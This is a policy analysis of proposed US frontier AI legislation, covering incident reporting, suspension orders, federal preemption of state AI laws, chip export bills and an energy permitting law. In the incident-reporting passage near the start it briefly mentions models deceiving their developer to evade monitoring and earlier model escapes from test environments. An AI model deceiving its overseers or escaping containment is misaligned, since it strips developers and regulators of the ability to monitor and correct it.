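A frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the 15 days in the June draft. The period would begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

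The bill narrows the list of reportable incidents in one respect. The June draft included any failure of a model's safeguards. The bill replaces this with actual harm from a catastrophic risk, so a company whose safeguard failed without causing harm might no longer have to report it. The bill also adds cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Both texts include loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

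The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted as loss of control, although the bill does not define the term. A 72-hour rule would not have made OpenAI recognise its own models any sooner, because the 72 hours begin only when the developer knows of the incident. The rule might have helped more with the earlier escapes from test environments, since the government would have learned of them before the attack if OpenAI had recognised them as losses of control.

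Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, referred to the break-in when she backed the bill and said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the bill would keep incident reports confidential. The under secretary would receive them, state attorneys general could ask for copies, and Congress would get anonymised annual totals from January 2028.

Most violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, or up to $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general who had opted in could sue to collect the money, so enforcement would depend less on the administration's willingness to sue.

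### The power to suspend a model

The June draft had no equivalent of section 8 of the bill, which would let the commerce secretary order a developer to stop or limit work on a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has four steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to correct the problem, unless the danger is too immediate.
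2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary holds it and decides within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The secretary can replace it with a final order, supported by written findings, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

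An order could apply to development and internal use, so the secretary could act against an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face attack. The order would normally cover modified versions too. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The developer's protection would be weakest in the first 45 days, when no court could review the provisional order except on constitutional grounds and the hearing would be held by the secretary or an officer chosen by the secretary. If the secretary was wrong, six weeks without a main product would be costly for the company. Allowing a court to suspend the order sooner would protect the company better, but it could put a dangerous model back into use before anyone had examined it. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice.

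Section 8 would also take some power away from the executive branch. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them from the public. Trahan argued that this showed the need for a statute, complaining of "No law. No process. No oversight" (quoted in Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Under the bill, officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. A developer could sue over any other restriction based substantially on such a risk. The administration could still give a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign buyers, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

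This clause may be the bill's best chance of attracting members who want to limit presidential power. It fits Wallach's remark that veto overrides are easiest to imagine for proposals that limit that power.

The table sets out the other main changes.

| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Official in charge | Director of CAISI | Under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Companies that need a licensed verifier | Annual revenue above $500 million | Very large tier only |
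| Money for the work | $100 million a year for CAISI in 2027–29, plus fees | Registration fees only |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Absent |
| Expiry of the main safety provisions | After three years | None |

Obernolte and Trahan may have intended other bills in the package to supply the money and the whistleblower protection. If the FRONTIER Act passed alone, the under secretary would have 180 days to write several sets of rules with no new appropriation. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary directly, which would avoid a slow confirmation but leave next year's Democratic Senate without a vote on the person who licenses the verifiers.

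### Referral, hearings and the House floor

The Speaker of the House sends each new bill to one or more committees, normally on the advice of the House parliamentarian. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce, and also to the Science Committee for the provisions within its jurisdiction, for a period that the Speaker would set later. Even if Energy and Commerce approved the bill, it might have to wait for the Science Committee until the Speaker imposed a deadline. Other committees could also ask to consider parts of the bill. The Judiciary Committee would have a plausible claim, because the bill creates a new crime and gives a single court exclusive jurisdiction.

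Neither Obernolte nor Trahan chairs Energy and Commerce, so they can ask for a hearing or a markup but cannot schedule one. Under committee rules, a majority of members can force a meeting, but members seldom do this against their own chair.

The FRONTIER Act needs a markup to correct its cross-references, as well as for political reasons. It numbers its definitions but refers to them by letter, so a reader has to work out that "subsection (l)" means paragraph 12. A court would probably understand what Congress intended, but a company facing a penalty of $1 million a day would still have a reason to dispute the meaning.

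Committee approval does not guarantee a floor vote either. The Speaker and the majority leader decide what comes to the floor, and the Rules Committee, which the Speaker effectively controls, sets the terms of debate. By mid-September, none of the bills the Science Committee approved in July had reached the floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow", according to Saxena.

On 16 September, Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a scheduled recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. The request had no procedural force, and the next day Obernolte was still planning for a hearing after the House returned in November. Members can bypass the Speaker with a discharge petition, which brings a bill out of committee if 218 of them sign it. Fewer than half that many Democrats had written to Johnson, and because the party was in the minority,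 it would have needed Republican signatures to reach 218.

No committee had amended the FRONTIER Act, so even a willing Speaker would have had no finished frontier AI bill to call up. The House would have had to either vote on the July text as it stood or amend it on the floor. With the election seven weeks away, the request was probably also a campaign message.

It is unclear whether Energy and Commerce held the hearing that Obernolte hoped for in November. Even after a hearing, the House could not have held the December vote he had in mind until the committee marked up the bill, the Speaker dealt with the Science Committee's share of it, and the leadership found floor time.

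### Trahan's revision

By 1 December, Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's changes to the bill. Her new version would displace only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, which the July text does not specifically regulate.

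If the dispute is over state law, Obernolte's reluctance is easy to understand, because the sponsors presented the July bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Some Democrats also valued that uniformity. Representative Scott Peters praised the bill for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork", so Trahan cannot assume that every original co-sponsor will follow her.

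Trahan will not need Obernolte's vote in the House next year. His support could be more useful in showing Republican senators that the bill is not partisan, especially since few members of either party know the technology as well as he does. But the June draft showed that a text acceptable to Obernolte could provoke organised Democratic opposition on its first day. Trahan may have decided that she has to unite her party before looking for Republican support in the Senate.

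The bill would lose little committee work by starting again in January, because none has been completed. Trahan could introduce the revised text as soon as the new House meets. The bill would probably return to Energy and Commerce, this time under a Democratic chair.

### A committee for AI

Some Democrats want to change the committee system instead of waiting for the existing committees to act. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined to rule out a select committee on AI, which the House would create solely for that subject. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but Schumer has not taken a position.

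The case for a single panel is strongest for a bill like the June draft, because eight committees would each have needed to learn the subject and schedule work on their part of the text. A dedicated committee could hire technical staff once and keep them between bills.

The chairs have an interest in keeping their power, but they also have practical reasons to object to a select committee. Energy and Commerce already has staff who know the Commerce Department and would have to oversee the new under secretary. A select committee would need time to hire its own. If the House created one and let every existing committee keep its rights over AI bills, it would add a stage to the process without removing any.

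Much depends on whether the panel can send bills to the floor. In 2007 the House created a select committee on global warming that could hold hearings and investigate but could not approve legislation. The climate bill that the House passed two years later went through Energy and Commerce. In 2002 the House gave a select committee authority over the bill to create the Department of Homeland Security. Standing committees sent recommendations, the select committee assembled the text, and the House passed the bill about a month after its introduction. The attacks of 11 September had taken place less than a year earlier, and both the president and the House leadership were pressing for a law.

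A joint committee could have similar authority. Congress gave such authority to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled nuclear legislation for both chambers from 1946 to 1977. Most joint committees since then have only studied or overseen a subject. For a new one to do more, committee chairs in both chambers would have to give up power.

The history of the FRONTIER Act only weakly supports any of these plans. By July Obernolte and Trahan had already reduced eight possible committees to two, and the bill was still waiting. A select committee would not have given the House more working weeks before the election or required Johnson to schedule a vote. It would be more useful in January, when the Speaker will probably want a bill and the main risk of delay will be chairs competing to write it. Jeffries could avoid some of that competition without a new panel by choosing one committee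 to lead and setting short deadlines for the others.

The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus can start work without a committee chair's permission. Its members plan to help write bills and to assess the causes when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. A caucus cannot send a bill to the floor. It also cannot issue subpoenas, so its members will have to rely on contacts in companies and government for information.

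## The dispute over state AI laws

A frontier AI bill can fail even if most members of Congress support its safety requirements. In September, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, Saxena reported. There is much less agreement on preempting state law. Some Republicans and technology companies want a federal AI law largely because it would override state laws. Unions, safety groups and many Democrats refuse to give up state rules for weaker federal ones.

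Suppose that 62 senators support a set of safety duties: all 56 Democrats in the next Senate and six Republicans. Ten of the Democrats will not vote to displace state laws, and four of the Republicans will not vote for a bill that leaves them in place. A bill that displaces state laws would then get 52 votes, from 46 Democrats and six Republicans, while one that keeps them would get 58, from 56 Democrats and two Republicans. Neither would reach the 60 votes needed to end debate.

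The split is hypothetical, and the real one is probably messier because President Trump wants a federal law that forbids conflicting state laws. He is therefore more likely to veto a bill that keeps state laws, which would then need 67 votes in the Senate to override the veto.

### Ceilings, floors and moratoriums

Preemption takes several forms. A ceiling replaces state rules on a subject with a federal rule that states may not exceed. A floor displaces only state rules that are weaker than the federal one. Time-limited preemption lapses on a set date unless Congress renews it. A moratorium can stop states from regulating without setting a federal standard.

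The table applies each form to the reporting of safety incidents, with the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours as the federal deadline.

| Form | Federal deadline | State deadline of 24 hours | State deadline of 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 72 hours | Displaced | Displaced |
| Floor | 72 hours | Still applies | Displaced |
| Three-year ceiling | 72 hours | Displaced for three years | Displaced for three years |
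| Moratorium without a federal standard | None | Displaced | Displaced |

Companies gain very little from a federal floor. A developer that already reports to the federal government within 72 hours can easily meet a 15-day state deadline, so removing that deadline saves it some paperwork at most. The more demanding 24-hour deadline stays in force.

A floor also requires someone to decide which of two laws is stricter. A state law might allow more time than the federal law but require more detail or cover more kinds of incident. Unless Congress gave an agency the job of comparing them, the courts would have to do it.

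### The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are very similar. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | More than 10²⁶ calculations | More than 10²⁶ calculations |
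| Revenue threshold for the main duties | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the law protects employees who report dangers. New York will supervise developers through a new office in its Department of Financial Services.

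Illinois has developed a frontier law too. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), lawyers at DLA Piper think the safety provisions of the Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The states' influence shows in the reporting deadlines, which were California's 15 days in the June draft and are New York's 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act.

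Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes a company hire an outside auditor or lets an official suspend a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would do both, so a federal ceiling based on it could leave large developers with more duties than they have now. Opponents of a ceiling also worry that states could no longer add duties as models improve, and that a federal administration hostile to regulation might not enforce existing duties.

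### The failed attempts of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort in the Senate. Because provisions in a reconciliation bill had to concern the budget, the Senate version made the moratorium a condition of new broadband money. It included no federal safety duties in exchange.

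The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal. He had negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians. After she withdrew her support, the measure had little chance of passing, so senators who favoured some kind of preemption had no reason to defend it.

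Republicans tried again in the autumn with the defence bill for fiscal 2026, but that attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House leaders abandoned it in early December, and on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.

### Why Executive Order 14365 cannot displace a state law

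Under the Constitution, federal law prevails over state law. Federal law here includes the Constitution itself, treaties, statutes and the regulations that agencies issue under statutes, but not presidential statements of policy. A developer in California therefore still has to obey SB 53, even if the president opposes it.

Congress has displaced state law in other industries through explicit statutes. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) cites airline prices and routes, and emissions from new vehicles, which states can regulate only with a federal waiver. No statute does this for frontier AI, so Executive Order 14365 works indirectly, by directing officials to sue states, withhold money from them and look for preemption in statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

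*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) sets a policy of "minimally burdensome" national regulation. It criticizes the prospect of 50 different state regimes, which it describes as especially hard on start-ups, and state laws that may force models to give false answers.

Members of both parties objected to the order. Senate Democrats led by Ed Markey introduced a bill to block it, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

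### The litigation task force

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Attorney General Pam Bondi created it on 9 January 2026. The task force can argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, is overridden by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

On 24 April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado, the only state whose AI law the order mentions. SB 24-205 required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. xAI argued that the law would force it to change its Grok model's output, in violation of the First Amendment, and that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination'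 Law*, 2026). The Justice Department argued instead that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it exempted efforts to increase diversity.

Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement without ruling against the law. Both sides had asked for the delay, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). xAI agreed to wait for the state's final rules before seeking an injunction, and the state agreed not to enforce the law until 14 days after a decision on the injunction request.

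Colorado then replaced the law with one that mainly requires notices to consumers. The new bill was introduced on 1 May and signed on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but it was not the only cause. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) traces the new text to a working group that the governor had convened the previous autumn, and the legislature had already postponed the old law once. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still on hold in October, when the attorney general was preparing a hearing on the new rules.

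In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department had also backed xAI's lawsuit against a Minnesota law. The law bans technology that adds realistic nudity to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. On 4 September, a federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. He did not consider whether the ban was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and xAI appealed.

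Neither case concerns a frontier safety law, and their arguments would not easily apply to one. SB 53 contains no rules on discrimination, so the equal protection claim would not apply to it. The commerce argument has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs whose meat is sold in the state, even though most of those pigs live in other states. A First Amendment claim against compulsory reports looks more promising. The order mentions state laws that compel disclosure, and most of SB 53 consists of disclosure duties.

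### The Commerce review and the broadband money

The order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until 11 March, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. Officials would use the list to choose targets for lawsuits and funding cuts. Commerce had not published it by 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and it is unclear whether the department has since.

The funding threat concerns the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with a budget of $42.45 billion. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the programme, expects about $21 billion to remain after states pay for their planned networks. As far as federal law allows, the order would deny states with onerous AI laws their share of the money for purposes other than building networks.

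In September, NTIA issued a notice on some of the remaining money but left the AI condition to later guidance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Even states without any AI law are waiting for that guidance. New Hampshire has nearly $200 million at stake, more than ten times what it received for networks. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that a bipartisan group of senators pressed Commerce at the end of September to hurry.

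A state that lost its broadband funding would have a good case in court. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told NTIA in March that an executive order could not give the agency the right to withhold broadband funds that Congress had appropriated. His letter appears in Community Networks' *BEAD 'Non-Deployment' Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*.

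The threat may still influence legislatures, because nobody outside the administration knows which laws it considers onerous. NTIA's chief of staff has said the agency plans to target only a handful. At a hearing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declined to say whether states would be safest passing no AI laws and called instead for shared best practices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance 'Over the Next Two Months'*.

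### The tasks for the FTC and the FCC

The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The order directed it to explain when that ban overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The commission missed the March deadline and published a proposal in July, by a vote of 2 to 0.

In its proposal, the FTC (2026) says that a company that secretly distorts its model's answers for ideological reasons may be deceiving its customers. It considers a state law that forces a company to do this "impliedly preempted" because the law would conflict with the federal ban on deception. The digital rights group EFF (2026) replied that the commission cannot displace state AI laws when Congress has not done so, and asked it to withdraw the proposal.

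Even a final statement would only give the FTC's interpretation of the statute, and a court could disagree. The statement was also less useful by the time it appeared, because Colorado had already replaced the law that served as its main example. The same argument would be weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, neither of which changes a model's answers.

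The task for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bears more directly on the frontier laws. The order directs the agency's chairman to open a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state rules. Opening the proceeding would not by itself displace any state rules. The chairman has 90 days to open it, counted from when Commerce publishes its list, so a late list delays the proceeding. The FCC would also have to find its authority in statutes about communications networks, which do not mention AI models.

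White House officials have also called legislators in Republican-led states to get AI bills changed, according to Axios. The calls have no legal force, but Republican legislators have political reasons to listen, and withdrawing a bill leaves no law for the task force to challenge.

### From the White House framework to Trahan's floor

The order also asked for a proposal to Congress, and the White House published a four-page legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It called on Congress to displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and could still control where data centres are built and how state governments use AI.

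The framework opposed any new federal body with power to write rules for AI in general, preferring existing agencies and industry standards. This makes it hard to combine with the FRONTIER Act, which gives an under secretary the power to write rules. On frontier safety, the framework comes close to preempting state laws while putting few federal requirements in their place. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, was by then drafting a bill that combined preemption with protections for children and creators.

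The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan proposed a different exchange. States could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but in return the largest developers would have federal safety duties. States could still regulate what happened when or after a company deployed a model. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". It said the draft would also affect two other California laws, AB 2013, on summaries of training data, and parts of SB 942, on watermarks for AI-generated content.

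The distinction between development and deployment is hard to apply to safety work. A company usually tests a model before release, which sounds like development, but the purpose is to decide whether the model is safe to release. If a state required a test as a condition of sale, it could claim to be regulating deployment, and the company would reply that the state was regulating how it built the model.

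The time limit did not satisfy opponents either. The federal duties for developers would expire with the preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress did not agree on a renewal, states could regulate again but would have lost three years of experience. Two technology trade associations supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, opposed it, although its president, Liz Shuler, said she would welcome serious rules on dangerous AI.

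Trahan's November revision replaces this with a floor. It should bring back some of the Democrats and unions that rejected the June draft, but it removes much of what Republicans and companies wanted from the bill. In the hypothetical Senate, Trahan has moved from the version with 52 votes towards the version with 58.

### The case for one national rule

The usual argument for uniformity is that complying with 50 sets of rules is costly. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, said that a patchwork of state laws would make the country fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The cost argument is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. The main duties in California and New York apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, which can afford the legal work.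 The two laws are also similar enough that a company can use most of the same documents for both.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues more convincingly that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule on training affects people who had no vote there. In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, Frazier (2025) adds that SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain rigid thresholds that are unlikely to suit future models. He wants Congress to collect evidence and encourage experiments by AI companies before it imposes strict precautions.

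Congress should set national AI policy, since Californians should not decide it for everyone else. But the 2025 moratorium would have left people in every state without a policy. Frazier's objection to rigid thresholds also applies to federal law, and Congress may take longer than a state to correct a mistake.

The federal government can assess some security risks from AI better than any state can. Its intelligence agencies know about foreign cyber operations and weapons programmes, and CAISI can test models for related dangers. State officials can require a report on such risks, but they may lack the classified information needed to judge it.

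### The case for state experiments

States have acted where Congress has not. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that state legislators had been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled. State legislatures can also change their laws quickly. Colorado replaced its AI law within two weeks of the new bill's introduction, before the original law had taken effect.

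Letting states try different rules could show which ones work. This is a reasonable hope for rules on the use of AI, such as in hiring, because one state can require notices, another can require audits, and researchers can compare the results. It is less convincing for rules on training frontier models. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for each state, so it will tend to follow the strictest rule everywhere. Researchers would then have no less regulated models for comparison, and the other states would bear some of the burden of the experiment.

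States can still learn from each other how to administer AI laws. From January, California and New York will have different deadlines and supervising offices. Congress could find out how many incidents companies report under each state's law, and whether officials do anything useful with the reports. A federal ceiling passed early in 2027 would end that comparison soon after it began.

Some of the duplication between state and federal rules could be removed without preemption. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own. A developer could then satisfy both governments with one federal report. If other states did the same, companies would get some of the benefits of a national standard, and states could still withdraw their acceptance if federal enforcement weakened. Companies would still face the risk of new and stricter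 state laws, so this is unlikely to satisfy those that want certainty.

That risk grew in November. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats flipped six governorships and took full control of six more state governments, and they think states may move faster than Congress. More state laws would strengthen the companies' demand for a ceiling, but would also give Democrats in Congress more to lose by accepting one, especially if the laws came from governors and legislators of their own party.

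## AI measures that Congress does pass

On 3 December President Trump signed an energy law that makes new data centres pay for the extra electricity infrastructure they need. A day later, three bills on AI chip exports were close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Congress can evidently legislate on AI even while the dispute over state laws holds up a frontier safety statute. It has done so through defence bills, spending bills, laws against a single harm, and bargains that gave each party something it wanted.

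### The defence bill and the GAIN AI Act

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy for the armed forces. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members treat it as a must-pass bill and try to attach measures that would not otherwise get floor time. The House and the Senate each write a version, negotiators agree on a single text, and both chambers vote on it without amendment. A measure on another committee's subject normally survives only if that committee's chair and the party leaders accept it.

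The NDAA for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, contained several AI measures. It gave the Treasury statutory authority to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, a programme that had previously rested on a 2023 executive order. It also required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI. It did not include preemption of state AI laws or the GAIN AI Act.

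The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Indiana Republican Senator Jim Banks, would have required chipmakers to offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then led lobbying to remove it, with White House support, as Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reports. Banks says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. The final bill omitted the act. Weeks later, the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip in China in return for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

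Trump did not have to veto anything, because a few negotiators can drop a provision from a defence bill in private, without any member having to cast a recorded vote against it.

### The three chip bills of 2026

Banks tried again in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which advanced with two other chip bills. The table is based on Eastland's account of the versions negotiators have accepted.

| Bill | What it would do | Main change or open point |
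|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China and other countries of concern; limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres | Reports differ on how long the ban lasts |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible |
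| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, then extend American controls to foreign suppliers such as ASML | Suppliers may service restricted machines with American permission; an earlier text banned servicing |

Eastland says the AI OVERWATCH ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an earlier revision as a permanent ban. Either would be stronger than the bill as introduced in the House. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that under that version, the Commerce Department would have notified Congress 30 days before approving certain chip licences, and Congress could have blocked a licence with a joint resolution. Because the president can veto a joint resolution, Congress would have needed enough votes to override a veto if he wanted to grant the licence.

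Banks got AI OVERWATCH into the Senate version of the defence package in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked debate on that version over its cost and Trump's military actions involving Iran. The motion to start debate got 50 votes, ten fewer than it needed. Eight days later the House passed its own version by 219 votes to 206, with only six Democrats in favour, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. The House version had no comparable chip restrictions, so the negotiators had to decide whether to keep the Senate's.

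House and Senate leaders agreed to attach all three bills to the defence bill. The last approval they needed came on 3 December from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for export controls. As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the final text, neither chamber had voted on it, and Trump would still have to sign it. The chip restrictions are therefore not yet law, though the record of past defence bills makes passage likely.

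### What the Nvidia scandal changed

Congress has passed AI measures that fund research or address specific harms, often with bipartisan support. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, enacted as part of the annual defense authorization bill, coordinates AI research across federal agencies. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither law sets safety requirements for developers of frontier models.

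The scandal also drew attention to how the administration had handled chip sales. On 19 November, a House committee chairman released licensing records showing that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. According to a committee summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, the department had also shown Nvidia its proposed conditions for the sales, and Nvidia passed on edits from Alibaba and ByteDance (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, 2026).

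The restrictions already had broad support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved AI OVERWATCH by 42 votes to 2 in January, nine months before the first report about Alice Huang. The scandal mainly weakened the opposition, because it made defending Nvidia's sales to China embarrassing for Republican leaders. In November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called new limits highly probable, and Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for them.

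The scandal's effect is hard to separate from the effects of two other changes. Republicans had just lost both chambers, which gave them a reason to settle export rules on their own terms before January. The ban was also easier for Trump to accept than the GAIN AI Act had been. He has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. The H200 is one generation older, so the ban as Eastland describes it would not by itself end the sales he approved.

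Congress is about to legislate because the politics changed. The best argument against the restrictions is that they give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its products. The scandal did nothing to settle that argument, and the evidence on it is much the same as it was a year ago.

### A law against one harm, and a year's money for CAISI

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored it, the Senate passed it unanimously, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The bill had been part of a must-pass spending package in December 2024 but was dropped when that package collapsed, and it became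 law only later, as a separate bill.

The victims were easy to identify and the harm needed no technical explanation. Congress could also have an existing agency, the FTC, enforce the removal duty. Digital rights groups objected that platforms would remove lawful images to be safe, but few members wanted to vote against the bill. The law regulates people who publish images and platforms that host them, so a company that trains an image model has no new duties unless it also publishes or hosts such images.

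Congress funds CAISI and its model testing through spending bills. The fiscal 2026 act that funds the Commerce Department and NIST passed in January 2026 by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. Its explanatory statement directs up to $10 million to CAISI, a tenth of the annual amount proposed in the June draft of the Great American AI Act.

This was an easy vote because it imposed nothing on companies, and members were voting on funding for whole departments. That funding is also a weak basis for regulation. It covers one year, and the existing government funding law expires on 11 December, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026). A centre that cannot count on next year's budget will struggle to recruit engineers whom AI companies also want.

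### The permitting bargain

The energy law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, passed the Senate in November by 62 votes to 33 and the House on 1 December by 249 to 176. Fifteen Democratic senators and 46 House Democrats voted for it, according to WSOC-TV's *Energy developers, lawmakers find common ground on permitting changes*. Without its Democratic votes, the bill would have had 47 votes in the Senate, far too few to end debate.

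The law speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. It sets a two-year timeline for major environmental reviews and a 150-day window for many lawsuits against approvals. It directs the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to revise its transmission pricing so that large data centres pay for the infrastructure they need, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that new data centres will need a plan to pay for the extra demand or build their own power supply.

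Both parties expect to gain from the law because it makes it harder for courts and later administrations to undo an approved project. That protects wind farms from Trump and gas pipelines from a future Democratic president. Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists thinks uncertainty about the outcome probably helped the bill. In KIOS's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026), she says both sides are betting that "their stuff is going to win out".

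Many Democrats who opposed the permitting reform bill wanted to wait until January, when their majorities could negotiate better terms, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Supporters answered that a Democratic Congress facing a Republican president might pass nothing. Democrats will have the same argument over any frontier AI bill that Trump is prepared to sign.

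Trump could have stopped the bill with a veto, because neither chamber passed it by the two-thirds majority needed to override one. In November, 73 senators voted to advance the bill, but only 62 voted for final passage, two short of two-thirds of those voting. The House vote was 35 short.

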